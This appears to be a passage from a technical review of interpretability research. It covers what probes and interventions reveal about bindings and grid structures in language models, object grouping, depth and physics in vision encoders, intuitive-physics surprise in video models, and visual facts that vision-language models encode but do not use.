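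The researchers then fitted the probe once for each of six models and kept it fixed while they changed the prompts. When they changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of interference, the score's mean advantage over the model's own confidence was 0.100, slightly less than the 0.120 under the original conditions. The advantage was positive for all six models under each change. When they made two changes at once, it became negative for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B. These comparisons leave out the spread-of-probability detector, so they don't show that a probe is worth using after a shift if that simpler method is available.

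A repair tests whether the decoded binding can affect the answer. Let $\mu_{\text{probe}}$ be the average activation for prompts whose correct answer is the action that the probe names, and $\mu_{\text{model}}$ the average for the action that the model names. If the two differ, the researchers change the activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + 0.5\,\lVert h \rVert\, \frac{\mu_{\text{probe}} - \mu_{\text{model}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{probe}} - \mu_{\text{model}} \rVert}$$

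and let the remaining layers run. The method needs no correct answers for the new prompts. With lists of six pairs, it raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B went from 32% to 75%, while Qwen2.5-14B, which was already right 89% of the time, gained less than one point. A random change of the same size corrected far fewer errors. The repair also did damage when the probe was wrong, and in one model it spoiled 36% of the answers that had been correct. In a separate replication with the layer and strength held fixed, it fixed at most 19% of errors in the four models outside the Pythia family.

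The method also failed when a later instruction replaced an earlier binding. On the prompts that Pythia-1.4B got wrong, the probe did little better than guessing among the listed actions. Changed states were readable in the beaker experiments, perhaps because the setup differed. T5 had been trained on the beaker texts, and its probe used the words for each beaker, whereas Ravulapalli and colleagues probed only the end of the question and counted only the prompts that the model got wrong. The updated binding may have been readable elsewhere in the prompt, or Pythia may never have formed it.

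### Structures learned from the prompt

A prompt can also define a whole arrangement of things. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave models a long random walk over a hidden grid in which each square has an unrelated word as its name. Words that follow each other in the prompt are neighbours on the grid. Earlier work had found that a model's activations for the words gradually take on the shape of the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B, partly with the ratio

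$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2},$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The ratio falls as the activations of neighbouring words move closer together.

They then tested whether the models could use the grid. After the walk, the prompt gave six to ten examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and the model had to name the partner of a new word. The open models were right only about 40% of the time on a 4-by-4 grid and mostly did badly on larger ones. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some exceeded 75% on the small grid, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The activations for the same words also reflected the grid less well in the examples than in the walk.

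A small change of format had a similar effect. The models reliably continued the walk when it was the start of their own reply. When it was in the user's message, a few formatting tokens before the reply, they often gave a word that was not a neighbour of the last one. The activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases, so probing alone would not have shown whether a model could continue the walk.

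Lepori and colleagues also tested four commercial models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Some did fairly well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. Given explicit coordinates, both Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly. The researchers had no access to the models' activations, so they asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. The models often recognised a grid. These results suggest that many errors arose either in working out the grid or in carrying it over to the task, but they don't show which. Newer models may do better.

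Apart from these tests of answers, nearly all the evidence on described situations comes from open models of at most 72 billion parameters, and much of it from far smaller ones. Barenholtz discusses one exception, in which Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) identified a story character's emotion from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the stories never named the emotion. On similar stories with twelve emotions, averaged static word vectors were enough to distinguish each emotion from the others with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, so decoding alone proves as little here as it does for maps. Sofroniew and colleagues also changed the model's behaviour by adding directions for these emotions to its activations, a kind of evidence that static word vectors cannot provide.

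## Reading depth, objects and motion out of vision models

The sentence "Alice lives in Paris" has separate words for the things it describes, but a vision encoder receives a photograph only as patches. It has to work out where one object ends and the next begins, how far away each is, and, in a video, what is happening to them. Training an encoder to predict labels such as "stop sign" does little to make it learn more than names. Most current encoders learn from other tasks, and the choice of task affects what a probe can read from them besides names.

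CLIP, an encoder from OpenAI, learned from captioned photographs. Its training adjusts an image network and a text network until each photograph's vector lies closer to the vector for its own caption than to those for other captions. This rewards the networks for encoding whatever captions tend to mention. The DINO encoders need no text. Their training rewards the network for giving matching outputs to different crops and recolourings of the same photograph, so a crop of a lorry's cab should produce much the same output as a crop of its trailer.

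A third kind of training hides parts of the input and has the network fill them in. MAE predicts the missing pixels in photographs, and VideoMAE does the same for video. V-JEPA, from Meta, predicts the activations that an encoder would produce for the hidden part of a video. Its encoder can learn to leave out unpredictable details, such as the leaves on a tree, that a pixel predictor would be penalised for getting wrong.

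### Grouping patches into objects

To test whether an encoder groups patches into objects, researchers can train a probe to predict from the activations of two patches whether they belong to the same object. They train it on pairs of patches from photographs in which the outlines of objects are known. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that several pretrained encoders contain this information, DINOv2 most clearly, and that they acquire it in training. Training an encoder to match views of the same image, such as one showing a truck's cab and another showing its trailer, might encourage this grouping. The paper doesn't establish that the grouping improves performance on any task.

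A high average accuracy can also hide a weakness. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probability of correctly grouping two patches of the same object falls with the distance $d$ between them and levels off above zero. An exponential curve describes the fall well, and one way to write it is

$$p(d) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-d/\ell},$$

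where $p_0$ is the probability for patches very close together, $p_\infty$ is the level it settles at, and $\ell$ sets how quickly it falls. With invented values of 0.95, 0.4 and three patches, the probability is 0.60 at a distance of three patches and 0.41 at twelve. The cab and the far end of the trailer would then often count as separate objects in a close-up of a lorry, although each would be joined to its neighbours.

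As this predicts, Singal found weaker grouping for large objects. Encoders were also worse at separating two objects of the same class, such as two parked cars, than objects of different classes. Partial occlusion made no difference once object size was taken into account. The same decay appeared with three kinds of probe, in DINO and CLIP, and in two photo collections, ADE20K and COCO, so it is probably a property of the encoders. The evidence would be stronger if a probe fitted on one collection also worked on the other.

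Grouping also involves deciding an object's shape, and people seem to use a rough shape when they predict collisions. In an earlier experiment, 178 people watched one polygon move towards another, which disappeared before the collision, and pressed a key when they thought the two had touched. At the same true collision time, they responded 31 milliseconds earlier on average when a concave side faced the moving polygon, as if they had partly filled in the dent.

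Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, tested whether segmentation models, which mark the pixels that belong to an object, show the same effect. They further trained 16 models on artificial polygons, none of which appeared in the human experiment. They then took each model's outlines from the first frame of the test videos, moved them at the true speed, and recorded when they overlapped. Early in training, the outlines were too coarse to match people's judgments. The match was best partway through, and larger models tended to reach that point sooner. Further training made the outlines more accurate but less like the shapes people seem to use. However, the models matched only the average human effect, and simple geometric smoothing of the true outlines reproduced that effect just as well.

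### Depth, pose and force

An image alone doesn't determine depth, as the half-size replica of the stop sign showed, so an encoder that represents distance must rely on regularities in its training images. In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested whether vision models represent three things: depth, the direction each visible surface faces, and which points in two photographs taken from different positions show the same spot. DINOv2's activations encoded depth and surface direction best, closely followed by those of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

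Shkolnikov (2026) used linear probes on 14 frozen models to measure joint angles, head direction, gaze and the position of objects. For hands, the probes were trained on 6,400 images and tested on 1,600 others from the same collection. The best probe was off by 6.1 degrees on average and had an $R^2$ of 0.56. Probes on raw pixels had a strongly negative $R^2$, so they did worse than always guessing the average angle. Even the best probe recovered little information about the thumb, whose angle varied less than those of the fingers. A vision-language model may lose much of this precision when it answers in text.

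Five encoders did almost equally well on hands, including CLIP, which learned from captions, and DINOv3, which learned from matching views. Two networks trained only to name objects in about a million labelled photographs did worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.38 for the transformer and 0.41 for the convolutional network. Shkolnikov concludes that the training task matters more than the architecture. The amount of data also explains part of the difference, because training the convolutional network on a larger labelled collection raised its score to 0.46.

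The way a probe combines patches can matter more than the choice of encoder. For head direction, Shkolnikov fitted probes on 16 people and tested them on four others. A probe on DINOv2 activations averaged over the whole image had an $R^2$ of only 0.05 for roll, the sideways tilt of the head. A probe that could give more weight to some patches reached 0.78. Shkolnikov used the test images in deciding when to stop training this second probe, so its score is probably somewhat too high, but the gap is large. The activations contained information about roll, but averaging in the background hid it. The gaze test was easier in one respect, because a random split put the same 15 people in both the training and the test images.

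In *NewtPhys*, Cavada, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested for quantities that have no visible outline. They placed scanned objects in three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes and simulated how the objects fall and collide, which gave them the exact forces at every pixel. They attached small decoders to ten frozen encoders and trained the decoders to map where collisions occur and how gravity acts on each object. The F1 score in the table is high only if a decoder finds most of the collision pixels and wrongly marks few others. In the other columns, lower is better.

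| Encoder | Training task | Collision F1 | Error in gravity's direction | Error in gravity's force | Same, with gravity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | matching views | 56.5 | 13.8° | 14.9 | 33.3 |
| CLIP | matching captions | 53.9 | 11.3° | 14.7 | 34.4 |
| SigLIP | matching captions | 40.9 | 41.9° | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| MiDaS | estimating depth | 55.0 | 12.1° | 15.1 | 33.8 |
| DeiT III | naming objects | 48.5 | 19.3° | 21.4 | 35.4 |
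| MAE | filling in pixels | 28.6 | 45.7° | 31.8 | 42.5 |

The fairest comparison of training tasks is between DINO and MAE, because both encoders have the same architecture and learned from the same photographs. The physical quantities were much easier to read from DINO, which learned by matching views, than from MAE, which learned by filling in missing pixels. But the training task alone doesn't determine the scores, since CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captions and scored very differently here, although larger versions of the two did equally well on hands.

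The last column comes from videos in which gravity varied between a tenth of its strength on Earth and about twice that strength. The decoders had trained only on Earth's gravity. Their estimates of its direction got no worse, since gravity still pointed down, but their estimates of its force got worse for all ten encoders. The force on an object of mass $m$ is

$$F = mg,$$

and $g$ was 9.81 metres per second squared in every training video. A decoder could therefore estimate the mass from the object's appearance and multiply it by a constant, without using how fast the object fell. This shortcut fails as soon as $g$ changes. The result doesn't show that the encoders lack information about acceleration, because the decoders had no reason to look for it. Training the decoders on varied gravity would help separate the two explanations. Cavada and colleagues did not test people on these tasks.

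### Surprise at impossible events

Because infants can't say whether they think a ball still exists behind a screen, psychologists show them two nearly identical scenes, one of which is impossible, and measure how long they look at each. Looking longer at the impossible scene suggests that it violated an expectation. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave V-JEPA a version of this test in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, measuring prediction error instead of looking time.

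V-JEPA's training already supplies the measure. An encoder $f$ processes the visible part of a video, and a predictor $p$ uses the result to predict the activations for the hidden part. A second encoder $\bar f$, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's, supplies the correct answer. Training reduces

$$\lVert p(f(V_{\text{visible}})) - \bar f(V_{\text{hidden}}) \rVert_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers. For the test, the visible part is the last few frames and the hidden part is the next few. If a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen then lifts to show nothing, the error should be larger than when the ball is still there. The researchers call this error surprise, and the model passes if it is higher for the impossible video of a pair.

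V-JEPA was right on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark, 66% in GRASP and 62% in InfLevel-lab. Guessing would give 50% on each. The model had trained on natural videos and never on these benchmarks. Surprise is measured from the model's own predictions, without a probe, so a correct result is evidence that the model uses what it has inferred about the scene. However, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave the best accuracy for each property, so the scores are a best case.

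The successes were uneven. The table gives the accuracy of a smaller V-JEPA model and of untrained networks on some of the properties.

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | objects don't vanish | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| IntPhys | objects keep their shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | unsupported objects fall | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | objects keep moving (inertia) | 62.0% | 54.3% |
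| InfLevel-lab | objects don't vanish | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA did not significantly outperform untrained networks on collisions or on solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the training videos contain few such interactions, or that the model receives too few frames per second to follow them. On a separate IntPhys test set, the main V-JEPA model did at least as well on every property as people recruited online, and both did worse when the impossible event happened behind a screen.

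VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than an untrained network on the same benchmarks. It had trained on different videos, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice between pixels and activations. Hiding random pixels instead of large blocks lowered V-JEPA's IntPhys accuracy by only about 5 points. The content of the training videos seems to matter more than the number of hours. A version of V-JEPA trained on just 128 hours of tutorial videos still scored above 70% on every property considered, while one trained only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing something, scored close to chance.

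### A harder test, and a search through the layers

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. Its videos come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball either rolls straight on or changes course, with or without a brick in its way. Rolling straight on is impossible with the brick and expected without it, so a model can't succeed by always treating the same path as odd.

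| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

Nearly all of V-JEPA's advantage disappeared, even though the figures for models are the best of several runs with different settings. People also had a harder task than the predictive models, since they rated videos one at a time while the models could compare surprise scores for the two videos in a pair. When the predictive models had to judge single videos, their accuracy was even closer to chance.

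V-JEPA may still have learned something general about objects despite the drop. It processes only a few seconds of video at once, so if a ball stays hidden for longer than that, the model no longer has any frames that show it. Bordes and colleagues consider memory a notable cause. Accuracy was also close to 50% with a fixed camera, the setting most like the older benchmarks, so camera motion can't fully explain the drop.

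A model might also represent whether an event is possible even if this doesn't affect its prediction error. Musa, Forghani and colleagues (*What, Where, and How*, 2026) looked for such information in every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They averaged the activations over all patches and frames of a video and fitted linear classifiers to three kinds of label. For camera movements, such as panning left or zooming in, the AUROC on test videos was 0.94 for VideoMAE-v2 and 0.91 for the better of two V-JEPA 2 models. For abnormal events in simulated surveillance footage, it was 0.62 for VideoMAE-v2 and 0.68 for V-JEPA 2. For the possible and impossible events of IntPhys 2, it was near chance level (0.5) at every layer of both models.

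The two training tasks therefore seem to favour different facts. Filling in pixels requires information about how the whole image shifts when the camera moves. Predicting activations may depend more on what objects and people are doing. But differences of 0.03 and 0.06 are small, and the models differ in more than their training task.

Averaging across patches makes the result for impossible events weaker evidence than it looks. A ball that vanishes affects a few patches for a fraction of a second, while a camera movement affects every patch in most frames. Averaging also kept a probe on DINOv2 from detecting the tilt of a head. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) probed the same two families of video model on the original IntPhys with more success. They added probes that keep the patches separate because averaging can obscure where and when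 something happens. Applying those probes to IntPhys 2 would show whether the information is missing or only hard to find. Either way, successful probes on the simpler scenes of IntPhys did not guarantee success on the more realistic scenes of IntPhys 2.

Musa and colleagues also followed the activations from frame to frame as a camera moved. The activations lay along smooth curves, so a straight line between two of them passed through points unlike the activations from any real frame. Moving along the curve stayed closer to real activations, which is useful for interventions.

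### Simulators learned from Atari screens

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) uses both probes and interventions to study two models, IRIS and DIAMOND, that learn to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Each model predicts the next frame from recent frames and the player's actions, so another program can practise the game without running the real one. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise step by step. The console's memory records the true positions of the ball and paddle, so no one had to label frames by hand.

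In Breakout, linear probes read the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from both simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND. Probes on raw pixels did too, with an $R^2$ above 0.998, so this result is little evidence of what the simulators learned. The ball's horizontal position is more informative, because probes on raw pixels failed to read it, with an $R^2$ of −1.31, while probes reached 0.85 on IRIS and 0.81 on DIAMOND. Probes on the part of IRIS that compresses single frames already reached 0.83, so its transformer added very little. The transformer may help track how the ball moves, which a probe for position in one frame can't measure.

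In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball did worse than guessing the average, while a probe with hidden layers reached 0.91. As with the black and white discs in Othello, the information was there even though the linear probe failed. All the test frames came from the same two games as the training frames, so the results don't show whether these probes would still work if the colours or layout changed.

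To test whether IRIS uses the ball's position in Breakout, Zhang pushed the model's activations by increasing amounts along the direction the probe had found, and measured how much the predicted next tokens changed. Larger pushes changed the predictions more, with a correlation of 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. But larger pushes in almost any direction would probably do the same, and the study reports no comparison with random directions. It also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. The changes were small too, about a sixteenth of those from an equal push along the paddle's direction. The Othello edits were stronger evidence because they changed the predicted moves to ones that were legal on the edited board. The equivalent test for IRIS would be to turn its predicted tokens back into a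 picture and check where the ball is.

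## When a vision-language model encodes a fact but does not use it

When a vision-language model calls a red traffic light green, its activations may never have contained the fact that the light was red, or they may have contained it without the fact affecting the answer. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) uses this example and calls the first case a representation failure and the second a utilization failure. Both produce the same wrong answer, but a representation failure calls for a better vision encoder, while a utilization failure calls for a language model that makes better use of the encoder it has.

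### How image vectors reach the answer

Most open vision-language models consist of an encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder produces a vector $f_i$ for each patch of the image. The projector $g$, a small trained network, turns it into a vector $v_i = g(f_i)$ of the length that the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then processes one long sequence,

$$v_1, \dots, v_n, q_1, \dots, q_m,$$

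where $q_1$ to $q_m$ are the vectors for the tokens of the question. Because attention runs only backwards and the image usually comes first, the activations at the image positions are the same whatever the question is. At the words "traffic light", attention can bring in information from the patches that show the lamp. The last position of the prompt then yields a probability for each possible first word of the answer.

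The colour can get lost at several points on this route. The encoder has to represent it, the projector has to preserve it, and attention has to retrieve it from the right patches. The colour information must then outweigh anything that favours the answer "green".

*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) found that activations at the question's tokens store information about the whole image. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that answers can depend on this stored information. The researchers had Qwen2.5-VL-32B count coloured objects and blocked attention to the image from chosen positions. When the model answered at once, blocking attention from the question lowered accuracy unless the block began after about layer 44, while blocking it from the answer made no difference. When the model wrote out its reasoning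 first, it continued to need the image. Blocking attention after 32 written tokens lowered accuracy about two thirds as much as blocking it from the start. Vision-language models therefore use images in many cases, but this leaves unexplained why some facts in an image have no effect.

### The encoder alone against the full model

To find out how much visual information goes unused, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, gave the same tasks to vision encoders and to the full models built on them. In three of the tasks, a dot marks a spot in one picture, and the model must say which of four lettered dots in a second picture corresponds to it. To answer from the encoder alone, the researchers took the vector $a$ at the first dot and chose the option whose vector $b$ gave the highest value of

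$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}.$$

This comparison needs no training, but the depth test required training a small decoder and then comparing the average depth of two objects. The full model received the images and a multiple-choice question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for DINOv2, for the full model built on it, and for that same model when a blank image replaced the real one.

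| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spot, different light or viewpoint | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Same part of a similar object | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Part with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Which picture shares an art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Which picture shows a different object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

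Guessing among four dots would be right 25% of the time, so the full model did worse than guessing on the first three tasks. It favoured certain letters and chose them in much the same proportions whether the image was real or blank. DINOv2 was the best of four encoders on five of the six tasks, but the full model built on it was not the best on any. Rankings of full models are therefore a poor guide to which encoder represents the most information.

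The comparison favours the encoder in two ways. First, the makers of these models trained only the projector when they joined the parts, and left the encoder and the language model unchanged. This can't be the whole explanation for the drop, because Fu and colleagues found the same drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose makers trained the encoder together with the rest. Second, the encoder's test supplied the positions of the dots and the rule for comparing them, while the full model had to find the dots in the picture and work out from the question that it should compare them.

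The information was still present inside the language model. The same comparisons mostly worked about as well as before when applied to the image positions after the projector and at later layers. In two tasks, however, the scores for DINOv2 fell sharply at the last layer.

### Estimating how many errors had the evidence

Veikherman and colleagues estimated the share of errors that are utilization failures. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. To look for evidence of the right answer, they applied the language model's output weights to the activations at the image positions, which ranks the whole vocabulary for each activation. For a red traffic light, the score at a patch is the share of rival colour words that rank below "red". A logistic regression combines the scores from all layers. The image comes before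 the question, so the question's wording can't affect these scores. A second probe tests whether the object itself is detectable by measuring how strongly the model attends from the object's name in the question to its place in the image. Together the two probes had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

When the models answered wrongly, the probes still found evidence for the object and the correct answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Some of these detections must be mistakes, so the researchers derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with the evidence encoded, $d$ the share in which the probes detect it, and $s$ the chance that they detect nothing when the evidence is absent. Errors without evidence make up a share $1-\mu$ of the total, and the probes correctly report nothing for a fraction $s$ of them. Therefore

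$$1 - d \ge s(1-\mu), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{1-d}{s}.$$

Nobody can measure $s$ directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues instead covered the object with 30% noise and used the rate at which the probes then found nothing. The published figures imply a rate of about 0.69 for LLaVA, which gives a lower bound of 77.5%. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

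The weak point is the use of noisy objects in place of real cases of missing evidence. An activation that identifies a fire engine may favour "red" even if it contains nothing about the colour in this photograph. Noise over the fire engine would weaken that cue too, so the probes might wrongly detect colour evidence less often with noisy objects than in real cases where it is missing. The true $s$ would then be lower than 0.69, and so would the bound. A colour can also score highly without ranking first. With eight candidate colours, "red" scores 6/7 at a patch if only "green" ranks above it, so some errors in the count may be cases where the encoded evidence favoured the wrong answer.

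The researchers increased attention from the text to the patches showing the object, which corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference gives some independent support that the probes had detected usable evidence, although three quarters of those errors remained. The method isn't a practical repair because someone has to mark the object first.

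### When a familiar thing has an extra leg

Errors are easiest to provoke when the correct answer contradicts what is normally true. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, VLMBias, with edited pictures of familiar things, such as a bird with three legs, a mammal with five, or an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe. Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1. All five identified the subjects and counted correctly in the original pictures. When an animal had an extra leg, they counted the legs correctly 2.12% of the time. Across seven kinds of picture, including chessboards and optical illusions, their average accuracy was 17.05%.

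Bayes' theorem, written as odds, shows how an expectation can override what is in the picture:

$$\frac{P(3 \mid \text{image})}{P(2 \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{image} \mid 3)}{P(\text{image} \mid 2)} \times \frac{P(3)}{P(2)}.$$

Suppose the picture is 200 times more likely if the bird has three legs than if it has two, but only one bird in 100,000 has three (both numbers are invented). The odds in favour of three legs are then 0.002, so "two" would be the better answer for ordinary photographs, where an apparent third leg is usually a twig or part of another bird. That answer is wrong on a benchmark where someone has added the leg on purpose. $P(y)$ has changed, as it does on motorways, where stop signs are rare.

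Vo and colleagues report that removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 points, perhaps because familiar surroundings strengthen the models' expectations. Longer written reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but reasoning beyond that point lowered it. Weak visual evidence may also contribute to the errors, since the models did slightly worse on birds than on mammals, which have thicker legs.

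The same thing happens with well-known optical illusions. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models keep their answer when a change to the picture reverses the correct one. A model that has learned that the two lines in a famous illusion are equal can answer correctly without comparing them, and it gives the same answer after someone lengthens one. The paper lists several likely causes, including the dominance of expectations from language, low image resolution, tangled visual representations, and training that never requires the answer to change with the picture.

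Some models from 2026 do much better on VLMBias. The scores below come from a comparison on ByteDance's *Seed2.0* page, which includes the company's own models.

| Model | VLMBias score |
|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Lite (April 2026 version) | 80.6 |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.8 |

The 2025 failure was therefore not a fixed limit of vision-language models, though even the best-scoring model still gets about one answer in five wrong. ByteDance has an interest in the result, and one overall benchmark score doesn't show how the models did on extra legs. The benchmark had also been public for almost a year by then, so developers could have trained on similar pictures. Testing the models on a new set of edits would show whether the improvement is general.

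### Following the extra leg through the layers

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, studied what happens inside a model when it miscounts, using 197 pairs of original and edited VLMBias pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the originals but only six of the edited pictures. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer before and after the edit.

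The researchers trained a separate probe at each layer to read a number from 1 to 9 from the activation at the last position of the prompt. Among the cases where the model had given the familiar number, a generally reliable probe at some middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one. At later layers, the probes favored the familiar number. In the remaining cases, no reliable middle-layer probe gave the true number a probability above 50%, so the model may sometimes have failed to encode it.

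Zhou and colleagues then measured how far each edit moved the probe's reading towards the true number and how far it moved the model's output. In the 3-billion-parameter model, these two effects were only weakly related in layers 12 to 23 but strongly related from layer 24 onwards. The relationship similarly strengthened in the later layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B.

A relation like this doesn't establish a cause, so they also swapped activations, though only in the smallest model. They ran the model on an original picture and replaced the activation at the last position of the prompt with the one from the edited picture. Swaps in the early and middle layers had little effect. The effect jumped at layer 27, where the gap between the scores for the true and the familiar number shifted by 0.067 when the swap came before the attention step and by 0.227 when it came after. Attention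 in that layer evidently brings in information about the extra leg from other positions. This resembles the Othello experiments, in which the next layer partly undid an edit to the previous one because it had access to unedited activations.

The size of the largest effect matters more than its location. A swap at the last layer reproduces the answer to the edited picture, so its effect of 0.301 is the edit's whole influence on the output. Since $e^{0.301} \approx 1.35$, an extra leg multiplied the odds of the true number against the familiar one by only about 1.35. A swap near the end must have nearly the full effect, whatever the model does with the picture. The middle layers give better evidence of unused information, because the number was readable there at the last position, yet moving that activation from one run to the other hardly changed the answer.

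### Answers that stay the same when the image is blurred

Another way to test whether a model uses an image is to remove detail and see if the answer changes. Zhou and colleagues blurred the pictures from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were no longer visible, and counted the answers that stayed the same at every step. Independent guesses on a yes-or-no question would all match the original answer less than 1% of the time. On RePOPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, about half of the answers never changed. More than 90% of these were correct, while accuracy across all questions fell sharply.

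A benchmark can therefore reward many answers that don't depend on fine detail. That isn't always a fault in the model. If a picture has no dog and the question is whether it has one, "no" is right at every level of blur. The unchanged answers are also a selected group, so their high accuracy doesn't mean that blur is harmless to the model in general.

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the region that the question was about. If $p$ is the model's distribution over next tokens for the clear image and $p'$ its distribution for the blurred one, the measure of sensitivity is

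$$\sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}.$$

A sample counts as insensitive if it scores below 0.05. Across six models and three benchmarks, the share of insensitive samples ranged from 40% to 97%. Some real changes fall below this threshold. For example, a drop in the probability of "yes" from 90% to 78% scores just under 0.05. The same samples tended to be insensitive in different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40.

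For 83 samples on which Qwen3-VL was insensitive, Zhang trained a linear probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clear ones. The probes were right 72% to 79% of the time, but the models' top answers changed on only 2% to 11% of the samples. On high-sensitivity samples, the probes reached 86% to 91% and the answers changed more often.

This shows that encoders can register a change that has little effect on the answer, but the probe detects the blur, not the fact in question. If a blurred traffic light is still recognisably red, the encoder should represent the blur and the answer should stay the same. Insensitive answers are also not always worse. For Qwen3-VL on POPE, an earlier version of RePOPE, the least sensitive fifth of samples had an error rate of 10.5%, while the most sensitive fifth had no errors. On another benchmark, MMVP, the error rate was 15% for the least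 sensitive fifth and 25% for the most sensitive. Zhang obtains a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 by subtracting the share of changed answers from the probe's accuracy, but the two quantities are on different scales, since guessing alone would give the probe 50%.

### Missing evidence, and influence in unexpected places

Some facts never reach the language model in usable form. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models of 158 million to about a billion parameters that take in pixel patches directly, without a pretrained encoder. They measured accuracy on the digits in the models' answers about scanned documents. Replacing a plain grey image with the real document raised accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. When the same language model had a pretrained encoder, SigLIP 2, this replacement raised accuracy from 62% to 90%. The language model could use the digits once an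 encoder supplied them, so the failure was in the representation.

The encoder's advantage came from the arrangement of the patches. When Ge and colleagues shuffled the patches, the models predicted text about equally well with and without the encoder on five of six types of image. A copy of the encoder with random weights didn't help, though it received only limited training. However, larger public models without an encoder, such as Gemma 4 12B, used the arrangement of document images almost as much as recent models with encoders did, so the weakness isn't inherent in the design.

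Language models can also make up for a weak encoder to some extent. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues blocked parts of the attention in three models built on CLIP. They found that CLIP's vectors already contain semantic information that the language model can read, and they argue that the language model can enrich those vectors where they fall short. A fact may therefore first be encoded in the language model's own layers, so the distinction between encoding and use doesn't match the division between encoder and language model. But Fu and colleagues note that when InternVL's encoder could not easily do a task, the full model couldn't either.

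A model's answer may also depend on activations outside the object in question. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, measured this by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They gave CLIP an image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt", and recorded how well the two matched. They then added noise to the image and restored one activation at a time from the clean run. The influence of an activation is the share of the lost match that it recovers:

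$$\Gamma = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

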